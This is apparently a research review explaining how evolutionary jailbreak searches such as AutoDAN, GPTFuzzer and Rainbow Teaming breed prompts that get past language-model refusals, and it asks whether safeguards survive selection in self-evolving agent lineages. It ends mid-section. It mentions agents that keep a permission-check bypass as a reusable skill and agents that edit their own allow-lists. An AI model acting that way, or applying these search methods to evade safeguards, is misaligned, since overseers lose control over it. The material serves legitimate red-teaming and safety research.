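# Evolutionary jailbreak search and the survival of AI safeguards under selection

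## Safeguards, jailbreaks and evolutionary search

Evolutionary jailbreak search is an automated method for finding inputs that make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. A program varies a collection of prompts, scores the model's responses, discards the low-scoring prompts and repeats the process with the rest. Security researchers use it to test models. It also serves as evidence in an argument about AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Developers now run systems that rewrite an agent's prompts, stored skills and program code and keep the versions that score best. The argument is that if selection among prompts gets round a model's safety behaviour so easily, safety behaviour in those agents will not survive selection either.

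### Where a safeguard can sit

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers use part of training to make the model decline harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. In adversarial training, developers write attacks and train the model to resist them. These methods produce a trained refusal, a disposition to decline that is stored in the weights. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a harmful request anyway.

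Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' figures on prompt injection, a related class of malicious input, for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling slowly.

Safeguards can also be written into a model's prompt. Companies that build a product on a model usually give it a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before anything the user writes. This text may include safety instructions, such as a rule against deleting files without asking. Prompt-level safeguards like this rule depend on earlier training. *AgentRedBench* (2026) cites the Instruction Hierarchy, a method of fine-tuning models to rank the system prompt above the user's text and the user's text above whatever a tool returns. Without such training,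 a model gives the rule about deleting files no special priority over other text.

The remaining safeguards sit outside the model and its prompt. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) covers several of these for agents, including separate judge models that watch an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, and "symbolic" guardrails that each enforce one specific class of requirement. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) uses "external" more narrowly, for controls that limit what an agent is able to do regardless of what it is disposed to do, and classes learned input and output classifiers as intrinsic. For questions about inheritance, it is more useful to ask who runs the control. A classifier that the operator runs on its own server counts as external because one agent does not pass it to the next. Most deployed systems can combine different kinds of safeguard. *International AI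 Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors, which it calls "defence-in-depth".

In an agent lineage, each agent inherits prompts, skills, memory or code from an earlier one, with changes. A descendant receives its parent's system prompt as text, so a safeguard written in that prompt lasts only until a revision removes or weakens the sentence that states it.

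If every agent in a lineage runs on the same model, rewriting prompts and code doesn't change the refusals trained into the model's weights. Changing the weights can weaken those refusals. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fine-tuned model that gains capability while its refusals become less reliable. Open-weight models are the most exposed because anyone can download and modify them. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a treatment meant to make such models resist harmful modification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed developers' documentation for a set of open-weight models and found no mention of tamper-resistant training.

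The operator applies external safeguards anew to every generation, so they do not depend on inheritance and a lineage cannot lose them. This holds only while the agent cannot change the safeguards. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes permission lists and configuration files that are outside the model but that an agent can edit, for example by adding an entry to the list of allowed actions.

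### Breeding a prompt for arithmetic

Evolutionary search is easiest to see in a harmless example. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) searched for an instruction that, placed before a question, would help Google's PaLM 2-L model solve more school-level word problems. The search started with a *population* of 50 candidates, each containing a pair of instructions. A candidate's *fitness* was its share of correct answers on 100 questions drawn at random from a training set. For *selection*, the program drew two candidates and replaced the less fit one with an altered copy of the other. The alteration is called *mutation*, and here a language model supplied it, usually by rewriting the winning instruction. In *crossover*, which happened one time in ten, an instruction from another candidate then replaced the new one, with fitter candidates more likely to be the donor. A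 *generation* ended once the whole population had competed in pairs.

Runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations. Testing every candidate afresh in each generation would mean marking between 100,000 and 150,000 answers per run. The best evolved prompt reached 83.9% on GSM8K, a standard set of maths word problems, while Plan-and-Solve+, a carefully hand-written strategy, got 60.5% from the same model. The winning prompt was little more than the word "solution" in capitals. A person probably wouldn't have designed it, and the procedure doesn't check whether a prompt makes sense to a reader.

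Promptbreeder changed the prompts given to PaLM 2-L during the run, but not the model itself. One of its nine mutation operators ignores the existing population and asks the language model for a new instruction based only on the problem description, so a strong prompt can appear without any selection among earlier prompts. Researchers therefore have to test in each experiment how much selection adds to asking a capable model many times.

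Copying only the current best candidate tends to work badly. *GEPA* (2025), a later prompt-evolution method, reports that such a search often settles on one dominant strategy and uses its remaining attempts without improving on it. GEPA instead records the best score on each training example and selects parents from the candidates that achieved those scores, so a prompt that is mediocre overall but unbeaten on one kind of problem can still be used to produce new prompts.

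The same loop can search for jailbreaks if it scores candidates by how close the model comes to a harmful answer instead of by arithmetic accuracy. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm much like the one above, GPTFuzzer borrows the seed pool of software fuzzing (testing a program with endless variants of known inputs), and Rainbow Teaming is a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate in each of many categories. All of them need a judge, the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether a response is harmful. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases that the judge counts as jailbreaks. A "case" may be a single attempt, a prompt, or a question that the attacker could try many times, and the same experiment can yield very different percentages depending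 on which one the researchers count.

### Bypassed or lost

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's behaviour as a policy π_θ(·|o), which gives the probability of each possible next action given an observation o. Here θ = (ψ, C), where ψ is the underlying model and C is the context it carries, such as its prompt and memory. This notation makes it easy to state the difference between jailbreaking an agent and evolving one.

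In a jailbreak search, ψ and C stay fixed and the attacker varies o. A successful attack *bypasses* the safeguard without altering it. The trained refusal is still in the weights and the safety instruction is still in the prompt, so the model will generally still refuse the same request in plain words.

In an agent lineage, C itself changes, along with tools, code and sometimes ψ. An instruction that was in C in one generation may be missing in the next, without any attacker or clever input. An ordinary request that the instruction used to stop may then go through, in that agent and in every descendant that doesn't regain the instruction. The lineage has *lost* that safeguard, but it may still have others, since an agent without its safety instruction can still refuse what its model was trained to refuse.

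Current methods rewrite the parts of an agent where prompt-level safeguards are stored. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes using GEPA to revise two coding agents. On a banking benchmark, GEPA revised one agent's system-prompt configuration and alternated between the other agent's prompt and a stored skill. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it could revise the whole agent, and one final version kept changes to the code through which it ran shell commands.

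Dong and colleagues distinguish self-evolution from search alone by inheritance. In self-evolution, an accepted change must affect the state that later versions start from. They represent this step with a gate G. If G accepts an update u to state s, the next state is Φ(s, u); otherwise it stays s. A jailbreak prompt, even a successful one, does not become part of the target's state s.

Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same trick for bypassing a permission check. The first failure is identical in both. One agent behaves unsafely but retains nothing. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and uses it again in later workflows, and a model trained on those workflows may also learn the shortcut. The second agent's permission check may still be intact, but its lineage no longer habitually complies with it.

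### What the score rewards

Whether a lineage loses a safeguard, and how fast, depends on what selection rewards. *Direct selection* rewards getting past the safeguard itself. Jailbreak search does this by design, and antibiotics do it to bacteria, since only the bacteria that survive the drug reproduce.

Under *correlated selection*, the score measures something other than safety, and safety changes as a side effect. If an evaluator rewards a coding agent for finished tasks and overlooks permission violations, it may keep favouring unsafe updates that nobody asked for, as Gong and colleagues point out. Correlated selection can also improve safety. A rule that makes an agent check before it deletes anything could raise its task score, and the same evaluator would then spread the rule.

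*Relaxed selection* occurs when nothing rewards keeping a trait, so random changes can remove it. For example, an agent may condense a successful episode into a short reusable skill and leave out the conditions under which the strategy was safe. If no test checks for those conditions, the summary scores as well as a complete one, and the omission persists. This is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because adding such a test puts the conditions back under selection. When selection directly favors bypassing safeguards, adding a test may not help, because selection can also favor ways around it.

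### The claim to test

The claim is that guardrails in evolving agent lineages will not last, because selection on prompts quickly finds ways around safety behaviour.

Versions of this conclusion have circulated for some years. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and militaries would make the most successful AI agents likely to have undesirable traits. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a sharper version in PNAS. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their rule that any imperfect control on the reproduction of AI systems selects most strongly for traits that escape it. Besides this argument from direct selection, they make one from correlated selection.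 Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which does affect it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks this overstates how close the danger is. He accepts that blind evolution of self-copying AI would be dangerous, but replies that humans still choose what today's agents are selected for, even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. He adds that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that human breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which limits their chance of catching rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, which bear on whether uncontrolled lineages could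 start but do not measure whether a safeguard survives in one.

Jailbreak results can't fill the gap either. They come from direct selection on an attacker's text, while agent developers mostly select for task performance, and the success of the first kind of selection tells us little about the side effects of the second. We also can't infer how fast a population of agents will change from the speed of a jailbreak search. The search can stop at its first success, and the attacker can reuse that prompt at will, but a population changes character only as some lineages displace others. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) concludes that natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted lineage starts out rare.

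The conclusion could also be true even if the premise is false. An agent might have lost its safety instruction in an earlier careless rewrite, even if no jailbreak works on the model it uses.

So the conclusion needs its own evidence, from studies that follow agents across generations and measure safety separately from task score. Even a clear decline in safety would need careful interpretation. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants do not establish that any of them inherited the failure, since the same cause may have affected them all. To show inheritance, researchers need a record of where each change came from and a separate test of each descendant.

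## How AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming select prompts

The argument about agent lineages starts from the premise that selecting among prompts quickly gets around trained refusals. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming, which appeared in 2023 and 2024, each select prompts differently. They were tested mostly on small open-weight models of the time, so their success rates are outdated, but newer searches still build on their selection procedures.

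The three methods differ in what they score and which candidates they keep. These choices determine what a reported success rate measures and how much searching produced it.

### AutoDAN: ranking prompts that all fail

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed AutoDAN to produce attack prompts that read like ordinary prose. An earlier automatic method, GCG, used the target model's gradients (the signals that guide training) to choose individual tokens (the word fragments a model reads), but it tended to produce gibberish that a simple filter can detect. Handwritten jailbreak prompts were fluent but slow to write, and model updates could make them useless. AutoDAN starts from one of these. A language model writes variations on it, which become the first population of a genetic algorithm.

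The obvious way to score a jailbreak prompt is to see whether it works. That is little help at the start of a search, because if the model refuses every candidate, they all score zero and selection has nothing to go on. Liu and colleagues scored something that varies even among failures. They fixed a short opening that a compliant answer might have, and measured how probable the target model made it. If t is the whole input (the attack prompt J together with the harmful request) and r₁, …, r_k are the tokens of the opening, the fitness of J is

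S(J) = log P(r₁, …, r_k | t) = Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | t, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

The score is never above zero, and higher is better. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of the compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will still almost never begin that way, but the score rises from about −13.8 to −6.9, so the search can detect the improvement. The attacker must be able to read the model's token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues ran their searches on open-weight models.

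In each round, the program copies the best-scoring part of the population, the *elites*, into the next round unchanged, so the best score can never fall. It fills the remaining places with the offspring of parents that it draws at random, choosing prompt Jᵢ with probability

P(Jᵢ) = exp(S(Jᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(S(Jⱼ))

This is the softmax function, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities. Because S is a logarithm, exp(S) is the probability of the compliant opening. If one prompt makes that opening twice as probable as another does, the program draws that prompt twice as often. But the scores of whole phrases can differ by several units, and a lead of five units makes a prompt about 148 times as likely to become a parent. One high-scoring prompt could therefore supply nearly all the parents in a round. Promptbreeder's contests between pairs favor high scorers less strongly, because the margin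 of a win doesn't matter.

AutoDAN searches at two levels. At the paragraph level, it swaps whole sentences between parent prompts and has a language model rewrite some of the results. At the sentence level, it gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averages this with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. This scoring is crude because a word in a good prompt gets a high score whether or not it helps, much as a neutral gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one. The two-level search still kept improving where a plain genetic algorithm stalled, and it did somewhat better on the hardest target.

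The search for a given request favors prompts that make a particular opening to the model's response more probable, but it doesn't use that probability to decide when to stop. It ends when the response contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, or when the program runs out of rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They ran a separate search for each request, so their attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack worked. On Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the handwritten prompt worked for 2.3% of requests, GCG for 45.4%, and AutoDAN for 60.8%. These figures count any response without a refusal phrase as a success. When a language model instead judged whether the response answered the request, AutoDAN's rate on Llama 2 rose to 65.6%. On Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B, two chat models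 with weaker refusals, the handwritten prompt worked for about a third of requests and AutoDAN for about 98%.

A search took about 715 seconds per request on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate the full set of 520 requests takes more than four days. GCG needed about 922 seconds per request.

A prompt that AutoDAN evolved for one request often worked for others. Liu and colleagues tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list and succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 28% on Llama 2. Transfer between models depended heavily on the direction. Prompts evolved against Vicuna worked on Llama 2 for only about 6% of requests, so success against a weakly defended model is poor evidence about a better defended one. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 73% of requests, which is higher than their success rate on Llama 2 itself. For at least 63 requests, the search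 therefore ended with a prompt that failed on Llama 2 but worked on Vicuna.

### GPTFuzzer: a pool that only grows

The attacker in *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) only sends text and reads the reply, as any chatbot user can, so it doesn't need token probabilities. The design comes from AFL, a software fuzzer that saves any input that causes a crash or new behaviour. In GPTFuzzer the inputs are jailbreak templates, texts with a gap that any harmful question can fill. The search alters the template but not the question.

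GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates. In each round, the program picks one, and ChatGPT rewrites it or merges it with another. The program then inserts a harmful question into the new template and sends it to the target model. A classifier, which Yu and colleagues trained on responses they had labelled by hand, checks the reply. If the classifier detects a jailbreak, the program adds the new template to the pool, and otherwise discards it. A reply that includes warnings still counts as a jailbreak if it also supplies the forbidden content.

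Templates never leave the pool. Selection therefore consists of an entrance test and of the choice of which template to copy next. That choice involves a trade-off, because a round spent on a template that has worked before is a round not spent on one that might work better. One rule that Yu and colleagues tried, the upper confidence bound, gives every template the score

score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

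and picks the highest. Here r̄ is the average reward the template has earned, n is the number of times the program has picked it, and N is the number of rounds so far. The constant c sets how much weight to give to uncertainty.

With c = 1, suppose that after 100 rounds the program has picked template A 20 times and succeeded half the time. A's score is 0.5 + 0.66, or 1.16. The program has picked template B once and failed. B's average is zero, but its bonus for being nearly untried is 2.15, so the program picks B next. B's bonus shrinks with each pick, and after five more failures its score is just below A's. Because ln N keeps growing slowly, the program will eventually pick B again.

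Under this rule, the program can still get stuck on one family of templates, because the offspring of a successful early template tend to enter the pool and succeed as well. Yu and colleagues' preferred version, called MCTS-Explore, addresses this by storing the pool as a family tree. The human-written templates branch from the root, and each accepted template branches from the one it came from. To choose a parent, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score under the same formula. It normally continues to the end of a branch, but it has a fixed chance of stopping at each step, so older templates can become parents again.

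When a new template succeeds, the program credits every template on the path that led to it. The credit is

max(reward − α × path length, β)

where α is a penalty for each step down the tree and β is a small guaranteed minimum. A template with many ancestors therefore earns its family less than an equally successful template near the root. In effect, the program handicaps a lineage for its age, so that a single successful line doesn't take up the whole search.

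Before running the fuzzer, Yu and colleagues tried all 77 human-written templates on 100 harmful questions. For each question, at least one template got an answer from ChatGPT and at least one got an answer from Vicuna 7B, so evolving new templates could not improve the result by that measure. For 46 questions, no template got an answer from Llama 2 7B. The fuzzer then tried those 46, starting from the five human-written templates that had worked best on Llama 2, with a limit of 500 queries per question. It got answers to all 46, after about 22 queries on average.

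The 22 queries per question exclude the 7,700 that Yu and colleagues had already made, one for each pairing of template and question, to find the five templates they started from. Spread over the 46 questions, the screening adds about 167 queries each, for a total of roughly 190. When they started from all 77 templates instead, they succeeded on 43 of the 46 questions, at an average of 178 queries. So the screening moved most of the queries to an earlier stage. An attacker who already knew which templates worked could skip it, but the 22 queries would then measure only the last part of a search that other people had mostly completed.

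Yu and colleagues also looked for templates that would work on many questions. They allowed the program 50,000 queries and tried each new template on all 100 questions, so it could test only 500 templates. On Llama 2 7B, the best of these worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 20% for the best human-written template. The five best together covered 87%.

For the transfer test, GPTFuzzer ran its search on ChatGPT, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together, and kept only templates that succeeded on at least one question across all three models. It then tested the five best templates on 100 new questions and on models not used in the search. These templates got answers to over 90% of the questions from Anthropic's Claude 2, over 96% from Google's PaLM 2, over 60% from GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and around 80% from the largest Llama 2 model.

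That is far higher than AutoDAN's 6% from Vicuna to Llama 2, but the two tests were quite different. Yu and colleagues counted a question as jailbroken if any of the five templates worked. Their search had also favoured templates that worked on several models, including a smaller Llama 2, whereas an AutoDAN prompt only had to work on one.

### Rainbow Teaming: one winner per cell

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for a broad collection of prompts, both to survey a model's weaknesses and to provide material for safety training. A search for the single best prompt serves neither purpose well. The method is based on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

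MAP-Elites uses one function, f(x), to measure the fitness of a candidate x and another, d(x), to describe it by a few features that the researcher chooses in advance. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells called the *archive*. Each cell holds at most one candidate. In a search for arithmetic prompts, for example, the fitness might be accuracy, and the features might be prompt length and the kind of problem in the prompt's worked examples.

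The algorithm first places some random candidates in the archive. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one of the archive's occupants at random and make an altered copy.
2. Measure the copy's fitness, f(x), and its features, d(x).
3. Find the cell that matches those features, which may not be the parent's cell.
4. If the cell is empty, put the copy there. If it has an occupant, keep whichever of the two is fitter and discard the other.

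Each candidate therefore competes with only one other. A long prompt that gets 60% of problems right survives as long as no other long prompt does better, even if a short prompt elsewhere in the archive gets 84%. The long prompt can also have short offspring, which may score above 84%. Samvelyan and colleagues call such intermediate candidates stepping stones.

Rainbow Teaming's archive for safety tests is a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack, so it holds 100 prompts. The program departs from the usual order by first picking the cell that a new prompt should fill, with a preference for cells where the current prompt does badly. It then draws a parent from anywhere in the archive, and a language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent to fit the chosen cell. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the parent, because otherwise near-copies of one strong prompt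 could spread across the grid.

Rainbow Teaming chooses between a new prompt and the cell's current one by comparing the target model's answers to them. A judge, also Llama 2 70B, picks the more harmful answer over several rounds in which the program swaps the order of the answers, and the majority decides. Numerical scores have a maximum, and selection can't rank two prompts that both reach it. In a test with such scores, the archive soon almost stopped changing. In a comparison, a new prompt can still win however harmful the current prompt's answer is, so selection for more harmful answers continues long after the target has stopped refusing. AutoDAN, by contrast, stops searching on a request at the first success, as does GPTFuzzer when it attacks a single question.

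Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times on each of four models, for 2,000 iterations each time. When GPT-4 judged the final results, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew an unsafe response from Llama 2 7B and from Llama 3 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 were no more resistant, with rates of 90% or more at 13 and 70 billion parameters. The search needed no handwritten jailbreak to start from, but it still relied on human knowledge, because the language model that rewrote the prompts worked from examples that people had written for each style of attack.

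These percentages cover only the 100 surviving prompts, not the tens of thousands discarded during the search. The search could also choose its own harmful request within each category, so if a model refused one request about fraud and answered another, the second took the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the method without this freedom, on 100 specific harmful behaviours from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. Of the 1,000 prompts they generated, the benchmark's own classifier counted 8 as successful, covering 7 behaviours. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted 66, covering 41 behaviours. By either count, Rainbow Teaming failed on most of the specified behaviours, even though it can fill 92% of an archive when it chooses its own requests. It still did better than PAIR, a method in which a language model refines one attack at a time.

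On average, the prompts were about half as successful on other models as on the one they had evolved against, but success varied widely. Only 1% of the prompts from searches against Mistral worked on Llama 2, while 93% of those from searches against Vicuna worked on Mistral. The pattern resembles AutoDAN's. Averaged over the other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompts from the two Llama searches worked about 62% of the time and prompts from the Mistral and Vicuna searches about 30%. A prompt counted as successful in this test if any of four responses was unsafe, so the figures are somewhat higher than single attempts would give.

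### Seconds, queries and iterations

The three methods report their costs in different units, and the searches also stop at different points.

| Method | Reported cost | What one unit covers | When the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | About 715 seconds per request | Scoring, rewriting and testing a population on one GPU | At the first answer without a refusal phrase, or at a limit on rounds |
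| GPTFuzzer | About 22 queries per question, from the best seeds | One new template and one answer from the target | At the first jailbreak, or after 500 queries |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2,000 iterations per archive | A batch of new prompts, usually 16 to 32, with all the rewriting and judging | After 2,000 iterations, however many prompts already work |

Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 iterations can't be compared directly with GPTFuzzer's 22 queries, because each iteration involves many queries. At 16 to 32 prompts per batch, 2,000 iterations produce between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates. Each candidate requires seven model outputs, two for rewriting, one for the target's answer and four for the judge, so a full run needs between 224,000 and 448,000 outputs. Samvelyan and colleagues had access to between 128 and 256 A100 GPUs during the project, and a run typically took about two days.

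Dividing by the 100 cells gives 320 to 640 candidates per cell. This is much closer to GPTFuzzer's 178 queries from the full set of seeds, but the figures still aren't comparable. Rainbow Teaming keeps improving cells after their prompts have begun to work, so the total doesn't show how many candidates the first success took. GPTFuzzer was also working on questions that had resisted 77 human-written templates, while Rainbow Teaming picked its own questions.

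Running time in seconds is even less informative, because it depends on the hardware. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran an evolutionary search for toxic responses with a fixed budget of 1,000 evaluations, first in sequence and then with the work shared among parallel processes. The median run took 45,947 seconds in sequence and 14,270 seconds with four workers, so the parallel search was more than three times as fast even though it tried the same number of candidates. The best scores did not differ reliably, although seven runs per condition were only enough to detect a large difference.

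A method's success rate on the same model can vary greatly between test conditions. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) uses 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and lists AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 7B as 0.5%, a figure taken from earlier HarmBench tests. In the AutoDAN paper, Liu and colleagues report 60.8% for the same model, but with different requests and judges. They also ran Llama 2 without a system prompt, which may explain part of the gap, because they found that their search did poorly against a strong one. The resources used per success are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods when the number of successes can change by a factor of 100.

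The experiments therefore give no common speed that can be applied to agent lineages, but they do show that a round of selection takes less work when each candidate needs fewer tests. GPTFuzzer could score a template from a single reply when it worked on one question, but it needed 100 queries per template when it looked for templates that worked on 100 questions. An agent that has to complete a whole set of tasks before it can be compared with its rivals is more like the second case, and each of its tasks may take many steps.

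### Bigger archives, and species instead of cells

Later work has kept the basic loop of these searches and mostly tried to get more varied prompts for less computation. RainbowPlus changes two things about Rainbow Teaming. It lets a cell hold any number of prompts, and it scores each prompt separately instead of comparing it with the current holder. The fitness f(x) of a prompt is the probability that a judge model gives to the label "unsafe" for the target's response. If the program writes new prompts for cell z, it updates the cell's contents G(z) by

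G(z) ← G(z) ∪ {x : f(x) > η}

which means that every new prompt with a score above the threshold η goes in and nothing comes out. Separate scores save work, because the program no longer has to compare each newcomer with everything already in the cell. They also change the nature of the selection. In Rainbow Teaming a better prompt displaces a worse one. In RainbowPlus both stay, and because the program draws parents at random, a prompt that only just passed the threshold is as likely to have offspring as the best in its cell. This brings RainbowPlus closer to GPTFuzzer's pool with its entrance test.

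Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming over 1,000 iterations on four models. On Ministral 8B, the version of RainbowPlus that keeps everything collected an average of 10,418 prompts, against Rainbow Teaming's 100. With one of the six sets of starting prompts, its success rate was 87.4%, against 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. A variant that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell reached 95.6%. Rainbow Teaming's success rates were much lower here than in the original experiments, which used different target models. This could be partly because Dang and colleagues used a rewriting model with three billion parameters, while Samvelyan and colleagues used one with 70 billion.

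The extra prompts did not clearly add variety. Dang and colleagues measured diversity by how little the prompts' wording overlapped, and found about the same value for both methods on three of the four models and a lower value for RainbowPlus on Gemma 2. They computed this only for the variant with one prompt per cell, so how much the 10,418 prompts differ from one another is unknown. RainbowPlus was faster on Llama 3.1 8B (10.8 hours instead of 14.8) and Qwen2.5 7B (4.8 instead of 8.8), but slower on Gemma 2 (8.4 instead of 1.2) and Ministral (6.6 instead of 2.5).

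RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of HarmBench requests across 12 models, with each request counted at most once however many prompts succeeded. AutoDAN-Turbo, a later system that shares AutoDAN's first author, averaged 77.2% and took about nine times as long. Most of the 12 were open-weight models with around seven billion parameters. RainbowPlus did much worse on two newer commercial models from OpenAI, succeeding on 29% of requests for GPT-4o Mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4.1 Nano, at 20.5%.

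Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus both depend on a grid that people draw up beforehand, so an unforeseen kind of attack has no cell of its own. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) of the Rochester Institute of Technology describe a program that instead forms groups during the search. It sorts prompts into *species* by how similar their text is and what kind of response they produce. The highest-scoring member of each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader. If no leader is close enough, the prompt goes into a reserve, from which new species can form. Parents usually come from the same species. If a species stops improving, the program stops breeding from it and uses its queries elsewhere.

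Shelar and Desell measure fitness as the toxicity rating that an automatic moderation service gives the response. This differs from an attack success rate, since a response can be offensive without answering any harmful request. In their first experiment, with five runs per method, the search with species reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without them. In their later comparison, with a fixed number of evaluations and seven runs per method, the peaks for plain search, species-based search and RainbowPlus did not differ reliably. Which method was most diverse depended on the measure, as RainbowPlus spread its most toxic prompts over a wider range of meanings, while the species-based search produced more separate tight clusters.

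In the newest study in the series, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested whether the method of grouping prompts into species matters. They combined two measures of similarity with two clustering methods. One measure compares the general meaning of two prompts, and the other uses a model to estimate whether each prompt logically implies the other. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and took the mean score of the 50 best prompts as the result. The score was now a moderation service's rating for illicit content. A run with species took 18 to 22 hours on one A100 GPU.

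Selection made the 50 best prompts less diverse as the search went on, both in all four combinations that used species and in a search without them. The number of species did not predict the score. Two combinations tied for the highest median, 0.80, although one typically ended with 55 species and the other with two, one of which held nearly all the prompts that belonged to any species. The search without species had a median of 0.60, but results varied too much between runs to rank the two clustering methods reliably. The best prompts from the two tied searches differed in their range of topics. In the top tenth of the score range, the search with many species had 21 species, covering 20 topics. The other search had 70 prompts there that belonged to no species. They covered seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single starting question.

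## How much of the success is due to selection

AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming all keep and copy the better prompts, but this selection may not be why they succeed. Each search also uses human-written material, has a capable language model rewrite it, makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, and relies on a judge that may overcount successes. Any of these could produce a high success rate without selection.

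Selection itself contributes to a search's success when it is *cumulative*, meaning that later candidates inherit improvements from earlier ones and so are more likely to succeed. To measure that contribution, we need to know how well the search would do without inheritance.

### What independent tries achieve

Suppose that every try has the same chance q of getting past a refusal, and that no try learns from another. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

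1 − (1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000, but an attacker who tries 2,000 times has about an 86% chance of at least one success. So if a search tests 2,000 candidates per request and succeeds on 86% of requests, that success rate alone is not evidence of cumulative selection.

For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 tries, a language-model judge that counted specific and convincing answers found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

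Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) describe an attack made up of independent tries in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The program adds random typographical noise to a request, sends it, and repeats this until a judge flags a harmful answer or the tries run out. Every variant starts from the original request, so nothing passes from one try to the next. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, counted a request as jailbroken if any try worked, and read every flagged answer themselves.

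Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when Hughes and colleagues asked once without noise. The rate rose to 41% with 100 noisy tries and 78% with 10,000. With 10,000 tries, it was 89% on GPT-4o and at least 50% on all eight models in the text experiment. Hughes and colleagues matched many of the success rates reported for evolutionary search without selecting among prompts, and on stronger models than most of those searches were tested on.

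With 500 tries on each of three leading models, Best-of-N's noisy prompts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rate from resending the unchanged request. Varying the prompts can therefore help a great deal even if the program never breeds from the good ones.

The success rate also kept climbing over thousands of tries, which might look like a search making progress. If all requests were equally hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would imply a q of about 0.5%, and the rate would pass 99% by 1,000 tries. In fact it was 78% after 10,000, because some requests are much harder than others. The easy ones give way early and the hard ones keep adding successes later. Hughes and colleagues found that the curve roughly followed

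−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but also notes that averaging over prompts with unequal chances is a well-known way to get one. On either account, a long climb needs no learning.

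They also re-sent noisy prompts that had worked once, and these worked again only about 30% of the time. A search that accepts prompts after a single success will therefore accept many that were just lucky. But 30% is far above a fresh variant's success rate on most requests, so successful prompts do have something that a copy could inherit, and selection could help.

### Giving every method the same number of tries

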